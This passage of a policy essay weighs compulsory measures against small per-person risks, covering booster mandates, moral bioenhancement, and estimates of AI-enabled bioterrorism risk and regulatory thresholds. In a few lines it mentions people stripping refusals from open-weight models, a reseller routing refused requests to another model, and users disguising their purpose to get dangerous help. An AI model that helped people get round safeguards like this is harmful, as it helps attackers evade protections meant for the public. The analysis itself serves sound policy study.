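At the estimated rate of 1,000 exclusions for each transmission prevented, a government that excluded ten million people would directly prevent at most 10,000 transmissions. When everyone contributes about equally to a risk, adding up the risks does not make a poor measure into a good one, because the burdens add up at the same rate. It does answer the critic who says that a small risk per person leaves nothing worth preventing.

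Kraaijeveld also doubts two less direct arguments for a mandate. The first is that unvaccinated patients may fill hospitals that other people need, but we don't usually forbid dangerous sports to save hospital beds. The second is that it is unfair to enjoy herd immunity without contributing to it, but scientists increasingly thought that vaccines could not produce herd immunity to Covid-19.

### University booster mandates

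Bardosh, Krug and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 vaccine boosters for young adults*, made a more detailed calculation for students. As of May 2022, more than 300 North American colleges and university campuses required a booster dose. They estimated that between 31,207 and 42,836 people aged 18 to 29 would need a booster to prevent one Covid-19 hospital admission over six months. For each admission prevented, they expected at least 18.5 serious adverse events from the vaccine, including 1.5 to 4.6 cases of heart inflammation in males, which usually required hospital treatment. They also expected 1,430 to 4,626 reactions bad enough to interfere with a person's day.

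The first pair of numbers starts from an official American estimate, made before the Omicron variant appeared, that 8,738 Pfizer boosters or 11,994 Moderna boosters would prevent one hospital admission. Bardosh and colleagues divided both by 0.28, an estimate of how severe early Omicron was relative to Delta. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that estimate was 0.16 to 0.47, which by itself would put the Pfizer figure anywhere between about 18,600 and 54,600. The division also adjusts for milder illness but not for any change in how many people become infected. If Omicron infected more young adults than Delta did, each booster would have prevented more admissions than Bardosh and colleagues calculated.

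The figure of 18.5 comes from Pfizer's booster trial, in which blinded investigators attributed three serious adverse events among 5,055 people to the vaccine:

(3 ÷ 5,055) × 31,207 ≈ 18.5.

The figure of 18.5 rests on only three events, so a standard 95 per cent interval runs from about 4 to 54. The trial graded all three, a persistent rapid heartbeat and two cases of raised liver enzymes, as mild or moderate, so it is doubtful that each should count as much as a hospital admission. Heart inflammation is a better comparison because it also usually puts people in hospital. On that comparison, boosters still cause young men more harm than they prevent, but by a much smaller margin than 18.5 to one.

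The calculation has a more basic limitation for a harm principle, because it mostly compares benefits and harms to the students. The benefit to other people is covered by a separate judgement that the vaccines reduced transmission only modestly and briefly. If that judgement is right, the mandate is unjustified however one counts the risk, because it protected hardly anyone else and may have harmed the students. If boosters had protected others well, a small net harm to students would not have settled the matter, and the question would have been whether a university may impose a loss on one group to protect another.

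### Compulsory moral enhancement

Vaccination differs from catastrophic misuse because anyone who catches a disease may pass it on without meaning to. Compulsory moral bioenhancement is a much stranger proposal but a closer comparison. Moral enhancement means improving people's motives or conduct, and moral bioenhancement means doing so with drugs, genetic changes or other biological means. No existing treatment reliably stops a person from wanting to commit mass murder, but philosophers have argued for years about whether such a treatment should be compulsory.

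The debate began with a paper that Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu published in 2008. John Harris, one of their main critics, sets out their reasoning in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*. They argue that causing great harm is much easier than doing an equal amount of good, and that scientific progress makes it increasingly possible for a small group, or even one person, to harm millions with nuclear or biological weapons. Only a tiny fraction of humanity may be immoral enough to want this, they say, but in a population as large as the Earth's, some people are bound to be.

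Persson and Savulescu concluded that safe and effective moral enhancement should be "obligatory, like education or fluoride in the water" (quoted in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*), because the people who most need it are the least likely to choose it. This reasoning does not assume that the average person is dangerous, and it would apply even if only one person were. According to *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement*, the two philosophers have since moved away from compulsion, although Rakić and Ćirković (2016), in *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement*, complain that they have not taken a stand against it.

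Harris replied that moral enhancement must consist largely of cognitive enhancement, which means improving people's ability to reason and understand. This may be true of someone whose cruelty depends on a false belief, such as a racist who could learn better. It is less convincing about a person who understands that mass murder is wrong and wants to commit it anyway. Vojin Rakić argued in *Voluntary moral enhancement and the survival-at-any-cost bias* that Harris passes too quickly over the gap between what we do and what we believe is right. Better reasoning might reduce the number of would-be killers, but even if it dissuaded nine out of ten, the tenth could still kill thousands.

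Harris also objects that moral bioenhancement would take away people's freedom. Persson and Savulescu had imagined a "God Machine", a computer that predicts everyone's decisions and blocks the atrocious ones. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, asks whether anything could count as a moral enhancement if people could no longer choose to try to be good. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, answer that the machine would leave people with extensive freedom, and that preventing harm to victims justifies the loss of some freedom.

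They are right that nobody has a claim to the freedom to commit mass murder, and no version of the harm principle protects it. But to stop one killer, the machine has to monitor millions of people who were never going to kill anyone, and those people have to trust whoever runs it. Rakić and Ćirković argue that even an elected government would be deciding which acts people are allowed to will, and that it could use the same machine against its opponents. The danger lies in the control that the measure gives the state over harmless people, which would remain even if the treatment were medically safe.

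A third objection is Harris's worry that putting moral enhancement first would delay cognitive progress that could save lives. Gordon and Ragonese, who report this worry in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, add that doing so might also delay the development of moral enhancement itself.

Rakić proposes keeping moral enhancement voluntary. He and Ćirković argue that compulsion already does people a kind of existential harm, because freedom is an essential part of being human, and that we should resist a bias towards "survival at any cost". This argument has some force against the God Machine, but it is too broad as a general argument, because compulsory schooling also takes away some freedom and hardly anyone thinks it makes children less human.

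The voluntary proposal also does not address Persson and Savulescu's main point. Rakić and Ćirković themselves give terrorists and apocalyptic cults as examples of the people they fear, and members of such a cult are unlikely to volunteer for a treatment that would stop them from ending the world. A voluntary programme might help people who want to behave better and lack the will, but very few mass murderers are like that.

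### The same total from two kinds of risk

In the earlier example, the ten million tool owners cause an expected 1,000 deaths a year. The total is the same whether each owner has a 1 in 10,000 chance of accidentally killing one person that year (spread risk) or one owner deliberately kills 1,000 people (concentrated risk). Vaccination mostly involves spread risk, while catastrophic misuse involves concentrated risk, and measures that reduce one may have no effect on the other.

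| | Spread risk | Concentrated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths with no measure | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Nine million people stop voluntarily | 100 | 1,000, if the killer is not among them |
| The state stops one million people, chosen at random | 900 | A 1 in 10 chance of none, otherwise 1,000 |
| Expected deaths due to one typical person | 0.0001 | 0 |

The second row shows why supporters of compulsion are so insistent about catastrophic misuse. A public health campaign that persuades 90 per cent of people works very well against spread risk, and the state may reasonably leave the others alone. The same campaign may achieve nothing against concentrated risk, because the one dangerous person has strong reasons to refuse. A measure that works only if that person complies therefore cannot be voluntary.

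The last row supports the critic. Both cases average 0.0001 deaths per owner, but in the concentrated case that figure only reflects an official's ignorance of who the killer is. The other 9,999,999 people endanger nobody through their own conduct, and most of them know it. In the spread case, each person does expose others to a small danger, and no one, however well informed, can say beforehand who will cause a death.

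So Brennan's principle does not apply to them, because owning the same tool as a murderer is not taking part in the murder. If they contributed indirectly by keeping the tool on sale and giving the killer other buyers to hide among, as a supporter of the measure might argue, then everyone who uses cash would contribute to money laundering. Bernstein's objection about fuel-inefficient cars is stronger here, since a driver at least emits some of the fumes.

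Some people in the majority contribute to the risk, for example by removing an open-weight model's refusals and publishing the altered version, or by leaving a dangerous pathogen in an unlocked laboratory. But their conduct gives a legislator no reason to burden a student who uses the same model to summarise her lecture notes.

### Burdening people who add nothing to the danger

The state already compels people who have contributed nothing to a harm. A witness to a stabbing, for example, must give evidence in court. In *On Liberty*, Mill lists giving evidence among the acts that society may require for the benefit of others, along with doing one's share in the common defence and, in some circumstances, saving a life. He adds that compelling people to prevent a harm calls for much more caution than making them answer for doing one. On this view, a harmless buyer who has to sign a poison register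 is in much the same position as the witness.

Savulescu gives a modern version of this argument in *Mandatory Morality*. He thinks people have a duty of "easy rescue", a duty to help others when doing so requires little sacrifice, and that the state may use some coercion to enforce it. Compulsory moral enhancement could meet this test if the threat to humanity were grave and the treatment removed only the freedom to kill large numbers of innocent people. He developed the same test for compulsory vaccination during the Covid-19 pandemic. It allows the state to compel people who have not contributed to the danger.

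Hansson's account of fair risk-taking gives another reason, because harmless people are also potential victims. Suppose the ten million owners live in a country of 100 million people and the killer chooses his victims at random. Each owner then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying in an attack each year. A measure that halves that risk gives her some protection in return for her burden. The protection is small, so it can offset only a small burden. A libertarian may still refuse to count it because the owner never agreed to the exchange, but for anyone else it is a reasonable consideration.

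Both arguments support light burdens much better than heavy ones. Savulescu distinguishes two ways to limit what the state may demand. On a relative view, which he attributes to Peter Singer, a large burden on one person is justified if the benefit to others is proportionately larger. An absolute view limits what any individual must bear, whatever the benefit. The difference is very important for catastrophes, because if an attack might kill millions, the relative view could justify almost anything, including a treatment that kills some of the people who take it. A treatment that killed one patient in 100,000 would kill about 100 of our ten million owners, nearly all of whom would never have hurt anyone.

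Savulescu says we don't have to choose between these views when a measure's burden is small, because both allow such measures. When the burden is larger, the absolute view is the safer guide for legislators, because they are likely to misjudge how much good a measure will do, and harmless people would suffer for the mistake. People injured by a measure also have a strong claim to compensation. Bardosh and colleagues complained that American schemes did not reliably compensate students injured by compulsory vaccines, and the complaint would be even stronger if the students had posed no risk to anyone.

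A limit on the burden each person bears does not limit how many people bear it. A ten-minute form is a trivial burden for one owner, but ten million owners would together spend about 190 years filling it in. A supporter of compulsory measures who adds up small chances of harm across the whole population must also add up the small burdens.

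## Estimating the rate of a catastrophe that has hardly ever happened

The example of the ten million tool owners had a known rate of one mass killing a year. A legislator considering AI models has no such figure, because as far as anyone knows, nobody has yet used one to kill thousands of people. Developers have published model weights for years without a catastrophe. That record rules out some rates, but fewer than one might expect, so a critic who infers from it that the risk must be tiny may be wrong.

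### What a clean record rules out

Suppose that every trial, which might be a year or a single release, has the same unknown probability *p* of ending in catastrophe, and that the trials are independent. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a catastrophe is then

(1 − p)^n.

Statisticians conventionally reject a value of p, the probability of an event in each trial, if it would make the observed record less than 5 per cent likely. If the trials are independent, the probability of no events in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a 95 per cent upper bound on p of about 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

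Five years without a catastrophe are therefore compatible with a rate as high as 3/5, or 0.6 catastrophes a year. After 3,000 harmless releases, the upper bound is 1 in 1,000 per release, and at that rate we should expect one catastrophe from the next thousand releases. A government that relied only on waiting would need 3,000 years without a catastrophe to bring the bound down to 1 in 1,000 a year.

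Supporters of a mandate can also misuse this result by quoting 0.6 a year as an estimate of the risk. It is an upper bound, the highest rate that five years without a catastrophe do not strongly contradict, and a rate of zero fits those years better. The record is too short to distinguish a serious danger from a negligible one.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, and releases often aren't. CBS News found 8,000 models on Hugging Face that had had their refusals removed. Counting each as a separate harmless release would give a bound of about 1 in 2,700, but many are presumably variants of the same few originals, so they amount to far fewer than 8,000 trials. Some had been available for only a short time, and since nobody can recall published weights, somebody may still misuse a model that has been harmless so far.

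### Why past releases are a poor sample

A more serious problem is the assumption that p stays the same, because models keep getting more capable. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says tests clearly showed that some of the company's 2025 models were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It says the company can no longer give that assurance about its current models.

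Those models are closed, but Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, cites an estimate that open-weight models lag the best closed ones by only six months to a year. If so, most of the record without a catastrophe comes from models that could not have helped an attacker much. Suppose that only the last of the five years involved models capable of substantial help. Then n is 1, and the upper bound is three catastrophes a year, which excludes almost no plausible rate.

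The number of people who want to attack also changes. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than 5 a year to more than 15 in the 2010s. An attack rate measured in a quiet decade may therefore be much too low for the next one.

A legislator therefore has to base an estimate on something other than the record of releases, though none of this is evidence that the next model will be dangerous.

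### Multiplying a chain of estimates

The usual alternative is to divide the catastrophe into steps, estimate each one and multiply the estimates. People know something about how many biologists there are and how often terrorists' plans fail, even though no one has seen the whole sequence happen.

Righetti, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit organisation, did this for one scenario, in which a lone attacker or very small group makes a virus and starts an epidemic. He divided the people who could afford the equipment into three groups. The table multiplies his central estimates for a world without further help from AI. (His summary table labels the third row as the share who would be caught or stopped, but his calculation uses it as the share who would succeed.)

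| | Laboratory biologists with a PhD | Graduates in science and technology | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Share of those who would overcome the practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Share of those who would try in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
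| Attacks a year | 0.0060 | 0.0016 | 0.0005 |

The three groups together produce about 0.008 attacks a year. Righetti thinks that about 20 per cent of attacks would cause an epidemic that killed at least 10,000 people, and that such an epidemic would kill 2.5 million on average. So the expected harm is

0.0081 × 0.2 × 2,500,000 ≈ 4,000 deaths a year.

These figures strongly support the factual premise of the argument from low risk. The average person in the table has about a 1 in 27 billion chance of carrying out such an attack in a given year. Biologists make up fewer than one in a thousand of the people but account for nearly three quarters of the expected attacks. Even a biologist's chance is only about 1 in 25 million, but the expected deaths across the whole table still run to thousands a year.

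Small errors can compound into a large one because the calculation multiplies six numbers: the number of people, the four probabilities and the number of deaths. For most of these, an estimate within a factor of two would be good. But if all six were double their true values, the result would be 2^6, or 64, times too high. The true figure would then be about 60 deaths a year, whereas if all six were half their true values, it would be about 260,000.

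If the six errors are unrelated, they will probably not all point the same way. They partly cancel, and the typical combined error is closer to a factor of 2^√6, or about 5.5, which gives a range of roughly 700 to 22,000 deaths. But errors in a chain are often related. Someone who overrates terrorists' competence will probably do so at several links. The links also depend on one another, since a person who can make a virus is likely to be unusually capable, and so better than average at the practical steps. Righetti raises his estimate of practical success to allow for this.

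His range for the annual probability of an epidemic is 0.02 to 1.4 per cent, a seventyfold difference. Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions) reviewed the work, and their median estimate was 0.1 per cent, close to his 0.15 per cent. Because they were reviewing his model, their agreement is weaker support than an independent estimate would have been.

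The chain also covers only one route to catastrophe. It leaves out governments, larger groups, poisons and cyberattacks, so even an accurate estimate from it would understate the total risk of catastrophic misuse.

### How often people have tried

The hardest link to estimate is the share of people who would try. No terrorist has yet caused an epidemic, but quite a few have sought unconventional weapons. One database that Righetti uses records 581 attempts by terrorists to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, of which 263 succeeded. Individuals who wanted biological agents succeeded less often, in 10 of 48 cases. An older count found 14 twentieth-century cases of terrorists interested in a biological weapon, and they acquired one in eight of those cases.

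Acquiring an agent is much easier than killing thousands of people with it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed several times to make biological weapons before it turned to the nerve gas sarin. The success rates above are also probably too high, because an attempt that fails early may never be recorded in a database.

Very few of these people wanted an epidemic. Righetti judges that there have been about two cases in thirty years in which a science graduate might have pursued one, or 0.01 per million people a year. He also considers a comparison with the 32 recorded plots to kill an American president since the Second World War, which gives about 0.08 per million. He settles on 0.03 for graduates, but the data don't determine that number, and a reasonable person could defend either of the others.

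The public record may also miss most attempts. Eight incidents involving the poison ricin have become public in the United States this century, or about one every three years, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intended to use it. If they are right, the public count is too low by a factor of at least thirty. Governments may have better figures than researchers, since police do not publicise every plot they stop.

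### What monitored models have revealed

Developers of closed models have a newer source of evidence, because they can see what their users ask for. Anthropic's report covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes five cases in which people used Claude for work that could support biological weapons development. Another six cases involved conventional weapons, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The group in Yemen test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success. Banning the accounts did not always work, and in one of the biological cases the operator was back within days.

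The five biological cases involved working scientists whose research could serve medicine as well as weapons. Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm, so the cases should not be counted as attempted attacks. In a separate 30-day search of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, the company found about 35 research efforts and judged most to be ordinary civilian science.

These numbers cannot support a base rate, because Anthropic chose the cases for being notable and does not say how many people used Claude for biology over the same period. The cases also do not fit Righetti's chain, since several involve state-backed research programmes and none involves a lone killer. They do show that some skilled people will go to considerable trouble to get help with dangerous research, including disguising where they are and what the work is for.

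The count also leaves out anyone who used a different model. One platform that resold access to Claude used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. No developer's count includes people who run open-weight models on their own computers. Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no company had previously published evidence of this kind about biological weapons. If so, nobody can tell from the 2026 cases whether such attempts are becoming more common, because there is no count for 2025 to compare them with.

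### Asking experts for the answer

Another approach is to ask well-informed people for the final probability and let them combine the evidence in their own way. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading general forecasters. It asked them to estimate the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that probability would change if large language models (LLMs) reached certain capabilities or particular safeguards were in place.

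The median expert put the baseline at 0.3 per cent a year. The median estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if language models had several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. The baseline is twice Righetti's estimate for lone attackers, but the two don't conflict, because the baseline covers human-caused epidemics whoever is responsible.

A median can hide a lot of disagreement. Righetti drew on the same survey, in which the answers implied from 0.01 to 100 attempts a year per million science graduates, though he suspected that some participants had misread the question. The experts and the forecasters each split into two clusters on whether a design for a virus that could start an epidemic already exists, so each group's median may be a view that hardly any of its members hold.

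Waiting a decade would barely help to choose between two estimates of the risk that differ by a factor of five. If the true risk of such an epidemic is 0.3 per cent a year, the chance of ten years without one is 97 per cent. If the risk is 1.5 per cent a year, the chance is still 86 per cent.

The institute later collected forecasts about a randomised trial in which another organisation, Active Site, tested whether mid-2025 models helped people with laboratory work. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, superforecasters predicted the result better than specialists in biosecurity or virology did. After seeing the result, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates for 2028, and their answers moved closer together. But they had also seen one another's forecasts, which tends to make answers converge whether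 or not they become more accurate. The models in the trial are also now more than a year old.

The forecasters also said that they would think a human-caused outbreak twice as likely if a later trial found a fivefold improvement from AI. Righetti's chain gives almost the same answer. If five times as many people without a biology PhD could make a virus, and nothing changed for the biologists, the number of attacks would rise from 0.008 to 0.016 a year. Helping novices has a limited effect at first because most of the estimated risk comes from people who need the least help.

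The specialists predicted the trial less accurately, which is a reason to be cautious about the first survey, though predicting a laboratory result and predicting an epidemic are different skills. A panel of experts is still better than one legislator's intuition. Its forecasts can support a claim that the annual risk is more likely to be near 1 in 300 than near 1 in 3 or 1 in 300,000, but they are too imprecise to support a rule that depends on whether the risk is 0.3 or 0.6 per cent.

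### When the worst cases dominate the average

The number of deaths is hard to estimate for a different reason, which is that most epidemics kill relatively few people but a very small number kill tens of millions. Statisticians call this kind of distribution heavy-tailed, meaning extreme outcomes are rare but not rare enough to ignore when calculating an average.

Imagine that 99 of every 100 epidemics kill 100,000 people each and the other kills 200 million. The average is about 2.1 million deaths per epidemic, and the giant epidemic accounts for 95 per cent of it. Suppose a historian has good records of 50 epidemics. There is a 61 per cent chance that none of them was a giant, in which case the historian would estimate the average at 100,000, about a twentieth of the true figure. If exactly one was a giant, the estimate would be about 4.1 million, nearly twice the true figure.

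Righetti met the same difficulty with real data. Most of his sources implied an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. When he left out epidemics that killed more than 100 million people, the range fell to 0.4 million to 1.1 million. So the expected harm depends heavily on events that have almost never happened, and on whether a deliberately made virus could be as bad as the worst natural ones. The forecasters, and especially the subject experts, thought human-caused epidemics of that size were much less likely than the historical pattern implies.

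Uncertainty about the whole chain has a similar effect. Righetti's published estimate is 2,000 deaths a year, with a range from 146 to 35,000. The 2,000 is the median of his simulations, so half of them gave a higher figure, and some a much higher one. If his uncertainty is roughly lognormal, so that he thinks an estimate is about as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, the mean is about four times the median, or 8,000. Multiplying his central values, as above, gives 4,000. A regulator comparing expected deaths with the cost of a measure needs the mean, because the median would understate expected deaths by a factor of about four.

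### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Such wide ranges make it doubtful that a regulator should let a risk estimate decide whether a company may release a model. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, by Schuett, Williams and three colleagues at GovAI writing in a personal capacity, comments on draft guidance from the American standards agency NIST. They recommended that developers should not decide on deployment by comparing a risk estimate with a risk threshold, which is a limit on the probability and severity of harm, such as a 0.5 per cent annual chance of an epidemic. They also recommended that the guidance allow for capability thresholds, which concern what a model can do and whether its safeguards are adequate. They still wanted developers to estimate risk and check their estimates.

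Righetti's figures illustrate why this is sensible. He estimates that if AI helped novices with laboratory work and planning, and nobody took further precautions, the annual probability of an epidemic would rise to about 1 per cent, with a range of 0.15 to 13 per cent. A limit of 0.5 per cent falls inside that range, so the estimate cannot show whether the model passes. A developer who wanted to release the model could halve three of the factors in the estimate, each change being easy to defend, and report about 0.13 per cent, while a rival who wanted to stop the release could double them and report 8 per cent. By contrast, people can test a claim about what a model enables its users to do.

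But a capability threshold also depends on an estimate of risk. Righetti's threshold for laboratory help is met if, in a trial, AI enables ten more science graduates in every hundred to make a virus like influenza. The only good reason to choose ten rather than one or fifty is a belief about how many more attacks would follow and how many people they would kill, so a regulator who chooses ten has estimated the risk, perhaps without writing it down. Righetti explicitly estimates that crossing the thresholds for laboratory help and planning would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year, or roughly $100 billion in damage, which is the amount that defines severe harm in OpenAI's safety framework.

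An unstated estimate is also hard to correct. If the police and suppliers of laboratory materials became twice as good at stopping attackers, the same capability would carry about half the risk, but a fixed threshold would not change. The threshold may also depend on an unstated assumption about who the attacker is. Zhang complains that developers routinely fail to specify whom they are worried about. This matters because a model that adds little to a trained virologist's abilities may add a great deal to a novice's.

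Capability tests don't solve the problem of the empty record either. If testers try 300 times to get dangerous help from a model and fail every time, the success rate could still be as high as 1 in 100 under the 3/n rule, and a determined attacker can try more than 100 times. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

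Risk estimates are good enough to help a regulator decide, in advance and in public, roughly which capabilities should trigger a safeguard. The regulator can then test whether a particular model has them. If the regulator publishes the chain of estimates behind its threshold, a developer who thinks the threshold is too strict can say which estimate is wrong, and the regulator can revise it when better evidence arrives.

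## Weighing a small chance of a very large loss

Righetti's central estimates are that lone attackers or very small groups would start an epidemic only about once every 670 years, but that these epidemics would kill an average of about 4,000 people a year over the long run. A legislator could simply compare this average with the yearly deaths from other causes. But many people think a small chance of losing millions of lives differs in kind from steadily losing a few thousand, and they disagree about whether it deserves more attention or less.

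Two invented hazards with the same expected harm make a useful comparison. In a country of 300 million people, ten million own a certain product. Hazard A is a deliberate attack with the product, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in any year and would kill one million people. Hazard B is a set of fatal accidents with the product, each the fault of a different owner, which together kill 100 people every year.

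| | Hazard A | Hazard B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of any deaths in a year | 1 in 10,000 | Certain |
| Deaths in a year when it happens | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| Expected deaths a year | 100 | 100 |
| Each resident's yearly risk of dying from it | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 3 million |
| Average owner's yearly chance of causing it | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 100,000 |

Nearly every owner is harmless in both A and B, so the factual premise of the argument from low risk is true in both cases. Over a century, B kills 10,000 people, while A has a 99 per cent chance of killing nobody.

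### Comparing expected deaths

A regulator who goes by expected harm treats A and B as equally serious. Waisman (2014), in *Reasonable Precaution for the Individual*, values a life at $5 million, near the bottom of the range American agencies used. At that value, removing either hazard is worth up to $500 million a year, or $50 for each owner.

This gives no support to the strong form of the argument from low risk, because the harmlessness of most owners affects the calculation only by lowering the total. The weak form may still succeed. If a measure against A costs $2 billion a year, it costs four times what it could save. (The break-even probability, at which expected benefit equals cost, comes from the same comparison.)

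People often defend expected value because it works out best in the long run. That is true for B, where every year looks like the average, but for A the long run is about 10,000 years. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) discusses a similar objection from the philosopher Bradley Monton, who points out that each of us lives only once, and not for long enough to average out very rare gains and losses. Wilkinson thinks this has some force when a person is choosing for herself, but less when the question is how well the world goes, because that depends on many decisions by many people.

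A government is in a similar position, since it deals with many hazards at once. If it faced a thousand unrelated hazards like A and ignored each one as too unlikely, it would lose a million people about once a decade.

### Ignoring risks below a threshold

Under a de minimis threshold, a regulator ignores any risk whose probability is below a set level. If that level were 1 in 1,000 a year, she would ignore A and count B in full. This rule is the closest to the argument from low risk.

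Ignoring small risks is normal. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon put the threshold for ignoring a risk at 1 in 10,000, which he took to be a 56-year-old man's chance of dying on a given day, something that reasonable people don't worry about. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* lists his threshold with Condorcet's (1 in 144,768) and Monton's (1 in 2 quadrillion). The highest of these thresholds is 200 billion times the lowest, and hazard A's probability is exactly equal to Buffon's.

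Our habits are also a poor guide to which small risks we can reasonably ignore. Wilkinson cites experiments in which many people thought an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm was no worse than a safe one, or would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss. People who ignore a 1 in 100 chance will naturally ignore a 1 in 10,000 chance too, but that doesn't show that it is reasonable to ignore either.

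Even if everyone agreed on a threshold probability, they would still have to agree on the period it covers. A catastrophe with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in any given year has about a 1 in 100 chance of happening in a century. A regulator with a threshold of 1 in 1,000 would ignore the risk if she measured it per year but not if she measured it per century.

Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, turn this kind of problem into a dilemma. They first argue that the threshold has to depend on how many people are at risk, since a chance of death that a village of 100 might ignore could mean a great many deaths in a large enough population. The regulator must then choose whether to apply the threshold to small groups or to everybody. If she applies it group by group, she may find that the risk is negligible in every group even though somebody in the whole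 population is sure to die. For example, Hazard B gives each resident only a 1 in 3 million chance of dying, so a regulator who looks at residents one at a time would ignore 100 certain deaths a year.

If she instead applies the threshold to the whole population over time, the rule loses its main attraction, which was to save her a full analysis. To decide whether the risk from a new chemical is negligible, for example, she would have to consider every future year and the other chemicals that people are likely to introduce. Lundgren and Stefánsson think no ordinary decision-maker could do this.

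Small risks can also add up across products. If a hundred products each carried an independent hazard like A, a regulator who assessed each one separately would ignore them all, although together they would kill an expected 10,000 people a year. The same could happen with a hundred AI models if the risk from each release were just below the threshold.

The argument from low risk divides the hazard further, by individual owner. Each owner's chance of carrying out attack A is 1 in 100 billion, which almost anyone would call negligible, but this is just the original 1 in 10,000 divided among ten million people. A critic may reply that risk should be measured per owner because owners are the ones being compelled, but that is a moral claim about fairness to owners, and the low probability does not support it.

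Lundgren and Stefánsson have a separate objection to ignoring small risks completely. Suppose two paints for a playground are identical except that one carries a tiny risk of cancer for children with a rare condition. A committee that ignored the risk would have no reason to prefer the safer paint. By the same reasoning, a regulator who ignores A has no reason to order a test that would halve its probability at no cost.

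The regulator could let small risks break ties, but only between options that are otherwise exactly equal, so she would still refuse the test if it cost a dollar. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, propose a better version called tail discounting. Except to break ties, it sets aside the very best and very worst outcomes if their combined probability at either end is below the threshold. This avoids some technical problems, such as what to do when a detailed enough description makes every outcome improbable. But with a threshold of 1 in 1,000, she would still set aside the million deaths in A.

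Another repair is to use abnormality instead of probability as the test. Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, would let people ignore outcomes that are sufficiently abnormal. An event can be improbable without being abnormal. Any particular lottery ticket is very unlikely to win, but nobody needs a special explanation when it does. This test doesn't seem to help the critic, since it would not be especially abnormal for one person among tens of millions to want to commit mass murder.

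A threshold may still help in deciding which hazards to study first. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022), in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, respond to the risk researchers Aven and Seif, who defend thresholds as a practical way of handling risk. A small agency cannot investigate every hazard, so it may reasonably leave the least likely until last. That is a reason for not having studied A yet, but once somebody has studied A and found a cheap measure against it, the threshold is not a good reason to refuse that measure.

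### Precaution and the worst case

Supporters of compulsory measures often appeal to the precautionary principle, which treaties have included in various forms since the 1980s. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) describes it as the idea that people should take measures against an activity that can lead to catastrophe even if scientists have not fully established the cause and effect. Under this principle, critics cannot demand proof before anyone acts, but it does not settle how much evidence is enough or how burdensome the measures may be.

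Under maximin, a much more definite rule, a decision-maker chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose the state can remove only one of the two hazards. The worst outcome is a million deaths from A if it removes B, but only 100 deaths from B if it removes A. So under maximin the state should remove A, even if A had only a 1 in 10 trillion chance of happening. The argument from low risk fails completely under this rule, but only because the rule doesn't take probability into account.

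Defenders of maximin therefore restrict it. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner applies it only when decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and face alternatives with outcomes they could hardly accept. He took these three conditions from John Rawls and added that the threats must be realistic, which excludes merely imagined disasters.

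Hazard A fails the first condition, because we know its probability. Catastrophic misuse of AI comes closer to meeting it, but Righetti's seventyfold range still falls short of total ignorance. Whether the condition about gains is met depends on the measure, since giving up all open-weight models would sacrifice a great deal, while a short delay for testing usually sacrifices very little. So Gardiner's version can support a modest measure against a realistic catastrophe without supporting every measure.

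The legal scholar Cass Sunstein also argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that precautions carry risks of their own. If the state must avoid anything that might be catastrophic, it may have to avoid both the activity and the ban on it. For example, a future government could use a power to license AI models to silence opponents, and a regulator who compares worst cases has to include that one. Sunstein accepts a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. He says regulators should pay special attention to the worst case, but still consider what it costs to prevent and who pays.

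### Extra weight for large accidents

Some safety regulators have treated one accident that kills 100 people as worse than 100 accidents that kill one each. For hazardous sites such as chemical works, Dutch authorities long used a guide value for group risk, the yearly chance that a single accident kills at least a certain number of people. The chance was not supposed to exceed 1 in 100,000 for ten or more deaths, 1 in 10 million for 100 or more, or 1 in a billion for 1,000 or more. An accident with ten times as many victims had to be a hundred times rarer:

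F(N) ≤ 0.001 ÷ N²,

where F(N) is the yearly chance of an accident with at least N deaths.

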